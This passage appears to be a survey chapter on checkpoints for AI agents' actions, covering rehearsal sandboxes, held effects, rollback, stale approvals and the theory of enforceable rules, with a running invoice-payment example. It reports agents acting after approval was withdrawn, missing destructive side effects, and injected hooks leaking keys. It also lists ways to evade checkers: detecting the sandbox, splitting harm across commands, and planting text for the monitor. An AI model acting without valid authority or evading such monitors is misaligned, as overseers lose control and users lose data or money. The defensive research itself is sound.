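Rehearsal needs snapshots, tracing and isolation. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested whether a careful reading would work as well without them. A model read the command and the files it refers to, up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. The checker then received this prediction instead of the rehearsal report.

| What the checker received | Harmful outcomes | Harmless twins blocked |
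| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented at least as much harm as observation. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks out of 102, too few to mean much. But with prediction, the checker still blocked most of the harmless twins, including every compiled program, which the predicting model could not read. A user would soon switch off a checker like that. The main benefit of observation is that it lets safe commands through.

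The checker still has to interpret what it is shown correctly. When the checker used a weaker model, showing it the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report of effects also has to include the changed lines. Leaving them out raised harmful outcomes under the stronger model from 7.8% to 13.7%, and all of the increase came from overwritten files. Without those lines, an overwritten file appears only as a file with a new size, which is easier to miss than a deletion.

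Oddly, the checker did best with the least context. Given only the command and the observed effects, it let harm through in 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. This is probably a quirk of the benchmark, where the destroyed file is always one the user wanted to keep. In real projects, people sometimes ask agents to delete source files, and a checker that isn't shown the request can't tell whether a deletion is a mistake or what the user asked for.

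### Leaving the judgement to the agent

YoloFS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built in response to their 290 reports, also observes effects but has no separate checker. It is a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the user's real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a summary of what changed and can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a sensitive file.

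Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks with hidden side effects. It noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks but accepted the changes as normal in the other 3. In one of those 3, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent assumed this was part of deployment. The real files were still intact in all 11 tasks, so a user could have rejected the changes at the end. No users took part, so it is unknown how many would have noticed.

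Wu, Chen and colleagues reproduced the part of YoloFS that the agent sees and tested it on 102 dangerous tasks. The agent undid something in 66 tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The researchers conclude that the judgement should come from outside the agent. The results support that, but the reproduction left out the user's final review and the questions about sensitive files. The 35.3% in the table therefore shows how often the agent's own review fails, not how often YoloFS as a whole would.

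### Holding effects until the evidence arrives

Caper decides after each command, which is sometimes too early. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent following a setup guide from the web. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many harmless guides include this step, so refusing every hook would prevent a lot of legitimate work. But a checker can recognize a malicious hook only when it runs.

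Their system, Kairos, runs the agent in a small virtual machine and controls everything that leaves it. Kairos can release each effect, refuse it or defer the decision. In the example, it defers the decision on the hook and writes the hook to a copy of the project that only the agent can see. The agent continues working, and when it saves a version of the code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. Kairos refuses that request under a fixed rule, and a language model, given this evidence, discards the hook. A person could decide about the hook instead of the model.

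How Kairos holds an effect depends on what the agent needs next. Changes to files go into the copy. A request whose answer doesn't matter much, such as sending an email, waits at the boundary while the agent receives a stand-in reply. A request that fetches information has to go to the checker at once, because the agent needs the real answer. The Marlow Paper payment could wait like an email while the agent files the invoice. If the agent needed the bank's transaction number for the ledger, the decision could not wait. (Holding also lets a checkpoint enforce some rules that an immediate yes or no cannot.)

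Kairos checks effects against a written policy that names the trusted sources. It releases an effect at once if the destination, recipient or command came from one of those sources and the effect carries no data that the destination may not receive. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office applications with 629 planted attacks, the policy settled 83% of effects without the model when there was no attack. Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without any defence. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse everything the policy could not clear, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. The policy therefore provided the security, while deferring unclear effects to the model let the agent complete legitimate tasks that the policy alone would have blocked.

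When an attacker kept rewriting the planted text, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. These were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document and the model mistook the document's instructions for the user's. Holding effects also lowered success on longer, open-ended tasks. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their normal rate, and tasks that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%. The agent had been working from stand-in replies, and Kairos cannot erase those replies from the agent's memory when it refuses the real request.

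These benchmarks use simulated tools, so they tested Kairos's decisions, not whether its virtual machine can contain a real agent. Hempel and colleagues separately measured the delay at the real boundary, which was about two milliseconds for a file operation and a little over one for a network request. They guarantee only that nothing leaves before Kairos releases it, provided the isolation holds. Whether Kairos releases the right things depends on the policy and the model.

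Chen and colleagues hold effects for another reason, which is to judge a task as a whole. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to the team. Each step is normal, and a checker can detect the leak only by following the key from the log through the summary to the message. Their system, Cordon, keeps the message in an outbox until it has completed this check. In 45 risky workflows of this sort, Cordon stopped every violation before release, whereas checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed Cordon to catch violations that span several steps, so a wide margin on such workflows is to be expected.

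### Undoing what has already happened

Without a rehearsal or a hold, a user can only try to reverse the damage, and most agents offer little help with that. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Claude Code has a "rewind" function, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it undoes only the edits Claude makes directly, not changes made by shell commands, so it would not bring back source code deleted by the wrong "make clean".

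Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. If a password has leaked, restoring a backup cannot satisfy the third condition.

Restoring even a complete backup can cause new damage. In experiments where a colleague edited a file after an agent had changed it, rolling back to the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful method, which removed only the agent's change, kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before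 the agent started, so a test that compared only the first and last states would have shown a perfect recovery.

Caper mostly avoids this problem, because it decides within seconds and nobody else is normally working inside the agent's container. The longer a system holds changes, the more likely someone is to edit the same files in the meantime. This is a drawback of waiting for better evidence in Kairos and YoloFS, which can hold changes until the end of a task.

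### What a rehearsal cannot show

A rehearsal shows only what happens inside the isolated copy, which does not include the bank. If an agent rehearsed the payment to Marlow Paper, the report would list an attempted connection to the bank, but it could not show whether the account belongs to Marlow Paper or whether the bank would accept the order. If the call that deleted PocketOS's database had been rehearsed, Caper would have reported a failed connection to Railway, and the checker would still have had to work out the call's effect from the text of the command.

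Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest a proxy that answers such requests with placeholders, so the report at least shows the full request. Anything the program does next then depends on a made-up answer. Giving the rehearsal real network access would be more realistic, but any data the program sends would get out before the checker decides. It is better for the outside service to offer its own trial mode or delay, as Railway now does for deletions.

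Delayed effects are a second gap. A command may install a hook, schedule a job for midnight or leave a payment file in a folder that the accounting system empties every evening. The rehearsal accurately shows a new file but reveals little about the consequence. Caper instructs its model to look for things set up to run later, so the model can still judge the file by its contents, but it is then reading text again rather than observing an effect. Kairos can observe a hook if it runs while the write is on hold, but Kairos has to decide by the end of the task, so it would miss the midnight job.

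A program may also behave differently outside the rehearsal. Wu, Chen and colleagues name time, chance and the environment as possible causes. An attacker could also write a program that detects the sandbox and does nothing suspicious there, as malware has long done. Other options are to spread a harmful change over several commands that each look innocent, or to plant text in a file in the hope that the report will pass it to the checking model. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, so its figures of 6.7% and 7.8% are probably too optimistic for that case.

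For changes to local files, Caper partly solves the problem of a command behaving differently in the rehearsal and the real run. It keeps the result of the run that the model examined and never runs an approved command again. This does not work for a payment, because the real order can go to the bank only after the rehearsal, and by then the supplier register or the order itself may have changed.

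## What was approved must be what runs

At 10:00 the clerk approves the payment of €8,400 to Marlow Paper. The company has €12,000 in the bank, its limit for a single payment is €10,000, and the supplier register lists Marlow Paper as supplier 14. The payment software sends its orders to the bank at 10:20. Before then, a colleague may edit the register so that "supplier 14" points to a different account. Another payment may leave only €7,000 in the bank. The finance director may lower the limit to €8,000, or the clerk may spot a mistake and withdraw the approval. If the software records only that somebody approved the payment, it sends the order in all four cases.

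An action can change after it is approved but before it runs. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. European payment rules address part of the problem. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code with which a customer approves a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and that a change to either voids the code. But in four of the eight agent runtimes where the researchers could measure it, the action that ran could differ from the one approved.

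### Why a second check is not enough

*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that checking again just before the order leaves moves the gap between check and effect but doesn't close it. Suppose the account holds €12,000 and the checker records "allow" for a payment. An event outside the checker's control then reduces the balance to €7,000, at which the payment is no longer acceptable, but the recorded "allow" still triggers it. A second check doesn't help if the event happens after it. The complete remedy is to make the check and the effect one step that nothing can interrupt, for example by locking the account until the payment has gone through.

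The proof assumes the worst possible timing. If nothing else can change the account in the meantime, there is no gap. The proof also covers escalation to a human reviewer, which people tend to treat as the safest option. A reviewer's approval can become outdated just as a program's can, and a person usually takes far longer to answer. Some check therefore has to happen after the person decides, at the moment the action takes effect.

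### How agents behave when an approval lapses

Researchers have only recently begun to measure this gap in AI agents. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, counted two papers on it. In the first, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) judged that 56 of 66 office, banking and travel tasks contained a possible gap, because the agent reads something in one step and relies on it in a later one. Much of the delay between the two steps came from the model's thinking. Combining the two tool calls into one cut the delay from about 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

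In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real sites. In one test, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding and $700 by the time it clicked. All ten agents bought the ticket. The researchers tried defences on one agent. A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference, but software that watched the page and cancelled the click if anything relevant had changed stopped every failure in the 14 cases, each run ten times. The software added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds in which a change could still go undetected. On their own pages, the researchers timed the changes to happen between the agent's reading of the page and its click, so the results show that agents don't notice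 such changes but not how often they occur. The software also reacts to harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, and the study doesn't report how often it cancels clicks unnecessarily.

The most detailed study, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), tests what agents do when an approval lapses. Five models worked through 18 tasks on local test services. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Each model faced 36 such changes in each of three versions of the test. In the first version the agent was not told of the change, in the second it received a notice, and in the third it had a tool to check whether the approval still held. The table gives the number of runs in which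 the agent completed the task without valid authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of the requests.

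The failures in the first column are less serious than they look, because in 22 of the 36 cases nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task would have failed. The other 14 cases are a fairer test of attention, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 8 of them and Sonnet 9. The last column is more troubling, because most models did not reliably check for a withdrawal. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. The stronger models did respect a withdrawal once they knew of it.

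An ordinary test of whether the agent finished its job can miss this failure. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew approval just before the first change in three tasks from an established customer-service benchmark. Four of the models made the unauthorised change in every run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database.

Sometimes the agent itself makes an approval stale. In another test, someone had approved two changes to the same record, and all five models issued both at once. The first change altered the record that the second approval depended on, but the software still carried out the second change. Similarly, a clerk might approve two payments of €8,400 from an account that holds €12,000. The account can cover either payment, but after the first it no longer has enough for the second.

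The same study lists 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, have acknowledged and fixed. In five, an approval still applied after a change, such as a rewrite of the approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product executed. For instance, one approval prompt left out some of a command's arguments. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the list doesn't establish a rate for agents in general.

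### One exact action, one decision

Wu and colleagues, whose account of the path from request to effect supplied the stages of the invoice payment, propose a specification called EBL-Core for closing the gap. All four work for a security company, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which may have a commercial interest in such checks. The specification doesn't require a new policy language or a particular product. It sets out what a system must record when it decides, and what it must check again when it acts. Its decision function is

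Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

| Symbol | Meaning | For the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Γ_K | The decision function, applied under root policy K | The company's payment check |
| K | Root policy: rules that no local policy can weaken | At most €10,000, and only to registered accounts |
| P | Operational policy: local rules that can only add restrictions | The accounts department's limit of €9,000 and its demand for the clerk's approval |
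| I | The intent, as a structured record of what the user authorised | Pay invoice 2291 to Marlow Paper, up to €8,400, this week |
| x | One action with every relevant value fixed | Send €8,400 to this account number today, reference 2291 |
| Ev | All the evidence submitted | The register entry, a balance statement, the clerk's approval |
| Ctx | Other facts on which the decision depends | The account is open and holds €12,000 |
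| t | The time of the decision | 10:00 |
| d | The decision, ALLOW or DENY | ALLOW |
| r | A standard code for the reason | OK |
| π | The derivation: a record of the rules and evidence behind the decision, which another program can verify | Each rule passed and each piece of evidence valid |

The action x can't be a plan or a range, so "pay supplier 14" doesn't qualify if the software looks up the account number later.

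The function returns ALLOW only if the inputs are complete, the action stays within the intent, both policies permit it, and every piece of required evidence is valid. Because all these conditions must hold, a local policy can only shrink the set of permitted actions. The accounts department can lower the €10,000 root limit to €9,000, but if it writes €20,000, the root limit still applies. It also cannot remove the root policy's requirement for proof of the balance. This prevents local staff from loosening the root policy, but it does not protect against mistakes in the root policy itself.

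### Why missing evidence never counts

Each required fact gets one of five labels: VALID, UNKNOWN, MISSING, EXPIRED or CONFLICT. Only VALID satisfies the requirement, because the company's rule requires proof that the balance covers the payment. A missing statement provides no evidence of the balance, and an expired one shows only what the company had yesterday. If one statement gives €12,000 and another €7,000, accepting the higher figure would mean choosing the one that lets the payment through.

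Treating missing evidence as harmless would also create a security risk. An attacker could get a payment approved by cutting off the balance service, and an ordinary outage would have the same effect. The stricter rule means that an outage also stops legitimate payments. Distinguishing the four failures at least lets staff see whether to find a document, renew it or settle a contradiction. The system must then make a new decision, because the inputs have changed.

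### A grant that works once

An ALLOW decision doesn't yet permit a payment. The system first writes a record that ties the decision to the exact action, the policy versions, the evidence, the context and a period of validity. It does this with fingerprints, short codes computed from the data that change if the data changes. A separate step then issues a grant, a one-time permission to carry out that action. The grant starts as ISSUED and ends as CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED, after which it can never be used again.

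When the payment software presents the grant at 10:20, the system repeats the checks against current facts. The four changes from the start of the example now turn out differently:

- **The recipient.** The order contains the account number itself, so an edit to the register can't redirect the money. If someone alters the number in the order, its fingerprint no longer matches and the system refuses.
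- **The balance.** The recorded context says €12,000 and the account now holds €7,000, so the system refuses.
- **The limit.** The policy has a new version, so the grant is void. This holds even if the new version would still permit the payment.
- **The approval.** The clerk's withdrawal revokes the grant. If the withdrawal and the payment arrive together, whichever the system registers first wins.

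A refusal here means that the old decision no longer applies, and the agent can ask for a new one. But an irrelevant change can also void a grant. If the context includes the exact balance, as in the worked example by Wu and colleagues, a customer's payment of €50 into the account is enough. A company with a busy account would do better to record only that the balance covers the approved payment. Santos-Grueiro tested nine cases where something irrelevant had changed. A check tied to a version number for the whole service refused all nine actions, while a check tied only to the relevant facts allowed them all.

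The last requirement, which is the hardest, is that the final check, the use of the grant and the effect must form one uninterruptible step, as Fernandez's proof requires. Wu and colleagues leave the method to whoever builds the system. For the invoice, the grant is on the company's computer and the money is at the bank, so the company can't create that step alone. It can make sure it sends the order only once, but only the bank can confirm the balance in the same transaction that withdraws the money.

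*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar design, EffectMatch, in which each approval permits one execution and becomes void if the target, value or state changes. Two groups have arrived at much the same mechanism, which is mild evidence that it is the natural one, but not that it works in practice.

### What the tests of EBL-Core cover

Wu and colleagues built a small version of the system for one kind of financial transfer. It gave the expected decision and reason in all 34 fixed cases, which included malformed orders, broken policies and every kind of bad evidence. It also passed 15 checks on the life of a decision and its grant, such as an attempt to use a grant twice. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they attempted a withdrawal and a use at the same time, and no transfer followed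 a withdrawal.

These results show that someone can turn the rules into a working program, but they are little evidence of how the rules would work in a real payment system. The "transfer" was a test effect inside one Python program. That program kept its grants in memory behind a single lock, which made it easy to combine the check and the effect into one step. No bank, network or AI agent was involved. The same authors wrote the rules, the test cases, the program that made the decisions and the separate program that verified them, and the two programs share the code that computes fingerprints. The tests also don't measure how often the strict matching would refuse legitimate payments in a busy company.

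Wu and colleagues are candid about the limits. Besides leaving open whether the evidence is true, whether the recorded intent is what the person meant and whether the outcome is correct, EBL-Core does not establish:

- that the evidence is complete or its providers honest
- that the root policy is correct
- that every route to the effect passes through the check (complete mediation, which they assume)
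- that the signing keys and the people in charge of policy are secure
- that the system carrying out the action does exactly what the grant says
- that the effect occurred at all
- that the AI system is aligned or plans safely.

A payment to the forged account in a corrupted supplier register would therefore still go through, because the register entry counts as valid evidence.

### Independent parties who vouch for the facts

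*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) focuses on who supplies the evidence. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid licence, and a different institution vouches for each. Salfeld-Nebgen applies this old model to agents and calls it institutional attestation. The agent can plan freely but cannot carry out the designated actions itself.

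To deploy new software, for example, the agent declares the action to a central hub and receives a random identifier and a list of the attestations it needs. It collects them from three services, which run the tests, record the code reviews and scan for security flaws. Each service uses its own key to sign an attestation containing its result, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent doesn't hold these keys, so it can't forge the attestations it passes to the hub. The hub checks that every signature is genuine, that each attestation belongs to this request and has not expired, and that none is missing. It then applies a fixed rule, which in this example requires passing tests, at least 80% test coverage, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious vulnerabilities.

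In the Marlow Paper example, the company's bank could attest the balance and the clerk could attest the approval. Who attests the account number matters most. If the company's own register does, a corrupted entry gets a valid signature. The fraud fails if the supplier's bank must confirm that the account belongs to Marlow Paper. EBL-Core could use the same confirmation as evidence, but it does not require the source to be independent.

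EBL-Core is stricter about what the evidence covers. In Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment example, the signed test result contains the request's identifier and the coverage figure but doesn't name the software version. Unless the hub separately ties the identifier to one version, an agent could collect passing results for one build and deploy another. An implementer can fix this by adding the version's fingerprint to the signed message. The proposal includes a proof of concept and worked examples but no measurements. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature doesn't make a statement true and that true statements can serve a bad purpose.

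### How long evidence should last

An expiry time limits how stale a fact can be when the action runs. As a rough illustration, suppose the balance changes at random, on average λ times an hour, and the evidence is valid for w hours. The chance of at least one change before the evidence expires is 1 − e^(−λw). With one change an hour, that is about 22% for a 15-minute validity period and under 2% for a one-minute period. Salfeld-Nebgen describes the risk as bounded but not eliminated and, for facts that can change abruptly, recommends a short validity period or a fresh check just before execution.

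If the period is short, permission may run out before anyone can use it. Santos-Grueiro measured this with a one-time reservation, which an approval service issues and the service making the change then uses up. Sixteen workers ran at once, each changing a different record. On a desktop computer, almost no changes finished when the reservation lasted 100 milliseconds, about 99% finished when it lasted one second, and all finished when it lasted ten. The bottleneck was the program sending the requests, which typically took a third of a second between receiving a reservation and using it. With a faster arrangement on cloud machines, more than 95% finished within 100 milliseconds. The shortest workable period therefore depends on the speed of the whole system, and someone has to measure that speed before choosing the period.

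A longer reservation didn't help when all sixteen workers wanted to change the same record. Only one in sixteen succeeded, whether the reservation lasted one second or ten, because the first change made the other approvals out of date. A longer reservation also means a longer wait before a withdrawal takes effect, because the service making the change doesn't recheck the approval. A reservation issued just before the clerk withdraws approval remains usable until it expires.

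Every renewal also takes time and another call to an outside party, whose outage can stop the payment. Renewing a person's approval means interrupting that person again. So it makes little sense to give all the evidence for the invoice the same lifetime. The clerk's approval of a specific amount and account number could last until the end of the day, if the clerk can revoke it. The confirmation of Marlow Paper's account might last an hour, since suppliers seldom change banks. The balance can change at any moment, so the bank should check it as it makes the payment.

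## Which rules can be enforced with certainty, and why no checkpoint stops every unsafe action

A checkpoint cannot enforce every rule, even if every payment order passes through it, the order shows the amount and the account, and the bank receives exactly what the checker approved. It can enforce "pay no supplier more than €10,000 a day" without error, but not "every payment is eventually confirmed" if payments are irreversible. It also cannot enforce "never cause harm" without blocking some harmless actions.

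### Rules whose breaches show

A trace is the sequence of actions an agent has carried out, with all their values, such as "pay Marlow Paper €8,400, email the clerk, pay Marlow Paper €1,200". A rule divides all possible traces, including endless ones, into acceptable and unacceptable. The rule is a safety property if every breach occurs by some finite step and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair it. The trace up to that step is called a bad prefix. Under the daily limit, a bad prefix ends with the payment that takes the day's total above €10,000.

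The name can mislead. An action that respects every safety property the company has written is permitted, but it may not be safe.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that an execution monitor can enforce only safety properties. An execution monitor is a mechanism that watches a program step by step and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are examples. The limit arises because such a monitor sees only the current run, has no information about future steps, and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

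A monitor can enforce access control with certainty, because the violation is the forbidden access itself. It can also enforce "send no message after reading a file" by tracking whether the program has read one. It cannot enforce "no user waits forever", because a user who has waited a year may still get access tomorrow. Adding a maximum waiting time makes this rule a safety property. Strict secrecy is also unenforceable, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor cannot observe that run. Monitors that protect secrets therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file.

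Not every safety property is enforceable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) showed that Schneider's class is only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. It distinguishes a monitor that cannot observe the relevant events, which is the difficulty with "make clean", from one that has the information but lacks the computing power to use it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds that a monitor can observe some events without being able to prevent them, such as the passage of time. "Marlow Paper gets its money within 30 days" is a safety property because a breach can be seen on day 31, but a checkpoint that can only refuse payments cannot stop the deadline from passing.

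A monitor that can do more than stop the program can enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, technical report 2003, journal article 2005) describes monitors, called edit automata, that can also drop an action while the program continues, or insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can hold an action until some condition is met by dropping it and inserting it later, much as Kairos holds an agent's effects. It can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties, including rules that a trace may break for a while and then satisfy.

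### The exact boundary for agents

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies this theory to tool calls, which are often irreversible and can carry an unlimited range of amounts, names and account numbers. Ray's checkpoint, called a gate, has a record of which actions have already taken effect and must allow, block or replace each newly proposed action before it runs.

The gate is sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything for an agent whose proposals all obey the rule. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and a gate that allows everything is transparent. For a rule P that at least one trace obeys, Ray proves that a gate can meet both under this condition:

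P is enforceable ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

Good(P) is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. RA[T; Π] is the class of trace sets that a simple machine can recognise. The machine has a fixed number of internal states, a few registers for values such as an account number, and counters, including a separate one for each recipient if needed. T lists the comparisons and updates the machine may use. Π lists the yes-or-no facts it receives from outside, such as "this email contains personal data". If the gate may be any program, the second half of the condition requires that some program, given the facts in Π, can decide whether each finite trace is good.

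One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks an action exactly when it would take the machine into a bad state. The other half assumes that a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property, and derives a contradiction. For any such rule, some endless trace breaks the rule even though each finite part of it could still continue into an acceptable trace. Suppose the agent proposes that trace one action at a time. At each step, the actions proposed so far could have come from an agent that will obey the rule, so transparency requires the gate to allow the latest one. The gate therefore allows the whole trace, which breaks the rule. Ray shows that the argument also applies to gates that make random choices.

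The theorem assumes the facts in Π are always correct. The company's software can look up whether an account is in the register, but a model or person has to judge whether an email contains personal data, and will sometimes be wrong.

### A daily cap, step by step

One of Ray's examples is a cap on what an agent may pay each recipient per day. For each recipient k and day w, the gate keeps a running total, spent(k, w). If spent(k, w) + v ≤ c, where c is the cap, the gate allows a payment of v and adds v to the total. With a cap of €10,000, payments to Marlow Paper might go as follows.

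| Proposed payment | Paid that day so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 October, 09:00: €8,400 | €0 | €8,400 | Allow |
| 1 October, 11:00: €1,200 | €8,400 | €9,600 | Allow |
| 1 October, 14:00: €500 | €9,600 | €10,100 | Block |
| 1 October, 15:00: €400 | €9,600 | €10,000 | Allow |
| 2 October, 09:00: €500 | €0 | €500 | Allow |

The blocked payment leaves the total at €9,600, because the gate counts only money that has gone out. The gate could instead have replaced the €500 payment with one of €400. Ray proves that such replacements do not make any more rules enforceable, though they can make a block less disruptive.

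The date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot influence, or the agent could get a new allowance by giving a payment tomorrow's date. The gate also has to check and update the total in one step, or two simultaneous payments could both pass and together exceed the cap. If those conditions hold, the total never exceeds the cap, and the gate never blocks a payment that stays within it.

But the gate enforces only the rule as written. It allows a payment of €10,000 at 23:59 and another at 00:01. It also allows payments of €10,000 to each of five accounts that a forger has added to the register.

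### Why "eventually confirmed" is out of reach

Suppose the company wants every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. Even if a payment has gone unconfirmed for a year, the agent has not broken the rule, because the confirmation may still come. No finite record of the agent's actions can show a violation, so the rule is not a safety property.

The gate must allow or block the payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is already gone and the gate was not sound. Blocking the payment may stop an agent that was about to obey the rule, in which case the gate was not transparent.

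An edit automaton can hold the payment and release it together with the confirmation, so the money never leaves if no confirmation comes. Ray's gate cannot do this, because it must answer each proposal at once and cannot recall a payment. A real checkpoint that holds effects regains some of this ability, but only if the payment can wait. If the confirmation is Marlow Paper's receipt for the money, it can't arrive before the money does, so the checkpoint would hold the payment forever.

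The company would have to settle for a different rule. It could pay only after the warehouse has confirmed delivery, or it could make no new payment to a supplier while an earlier one has been unconfirmed for a week. The second rule limits the loss to payments already made. A gate can enforce either rule by refusing payments, although both will sometimes delay a harmless payment.

### Can anyone tell whether a rule will ever fire?

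Before relying on a rule, the company wants to know whether any sequence of actions could trigger the rule. Its €10,000 limit on a single payment never blocks anything while the accounts department has a €9,000 limit. This redundancy is harmless. A rule that can never be triggered because somebody typed the wrong unit is worse, since people will believe it protects them.

Ray describes a rule language for which no program can always determine whether a rule can ever block the agent. The language needs only two counters that a rule can raise, lower and test for zero. Computer scientists have long known that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. Someone could therefore take any program and write a rule that runs one of its instructions each time the agent acts, and blocks the agent when the program ends. The rule can block the agent if and only if the program eventually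 stops, and no general method can determine whether every program stops. Applying the rule is still easy, because each action requires only one more instruction.

Ray also identifies a more limited language that a program can always analyse. Its counters only go up. Each belongs to a single recipient or to a short fixed list, and rules may compare a counter only with a fixed number. Once a total has passed its cap, its exact value makes no difference, so for a cap of €10,000 in whole euros, the program only has to consider the values from 0 to 10,001. Recipients don't affect one another, so if any sequence of payments can break the cap, a sequence with a single recipient can. The analysis may still take a long time, but the memory it needs grows only moderately with the size of the rule set (the problem is in PSPACE).

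This language covers daily caps, rate limits, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access". It doesn't cover "never pay a supplier more than the sum of its invoices", which compares two growing totals. The difference between the totals acts like a counter that can go up and down, and Ray warns that comparisons between counters can make the general question undecidable again. That rule may be simple to analyse by hand, but no program is guaranteed to give an answer for every rule set in a language that allows such comparisons. This is a good reason to write the most important rules in the limited language.

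### What fixed rules achieve in practice

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used a simulated airline service desk to test how much fixed rules help an agent that makes ordinary mistakes, which none of these theorems shows. The booking software carries out any well-formed request, including those the airline's policy forbids. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 attempts at 50 tasks. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

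The researchers then added four short rules that check the database before each change. One allows a cancellation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. The others cover baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records that the agent has not read. Success rose to 42.0%, and a second round of 750 attempts showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated share of tasks that the agent would complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the user lies to get a cancellation. Because the cancellation rule relies on the booking record rather than the user's story, agents with the rules handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one of 16 without them.

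The rules differed greatly in quality. The cancellation rule blocked 161 changes across the researchers' runs, and every block was right. The baggage rule blocked 42 changes, 40 of which the correct solution required. A fixed rule with a wrong condition makes the same mistake every time. To avoid unnecessary blocks, the software around the rules also let a call through if a rule crashed, so a bug that crashed a rule would remove its guarantee.

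Correctly blocking an action doesn't ensure that the task succeeds. In one task, the agent kept hitting the same block and failed all five attempts. The rules also brought no gain at a retail service desk whose software already refuses forbidden requests. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success at the airline desk rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. They also chose the four rules using the same tasks they reported results on, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

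Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found much less benefit on an earlier version of the benchmark. Their checker was an AI model rather than a fixed rule, and one version had the written policy in its instructions. The agents used two small open models. By the researchers' count, the checker intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden actions, but the agents completed at most 5.3% of tasks without breaking the policy. With the checker, agents also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as without it, which is the "tax" in the title.

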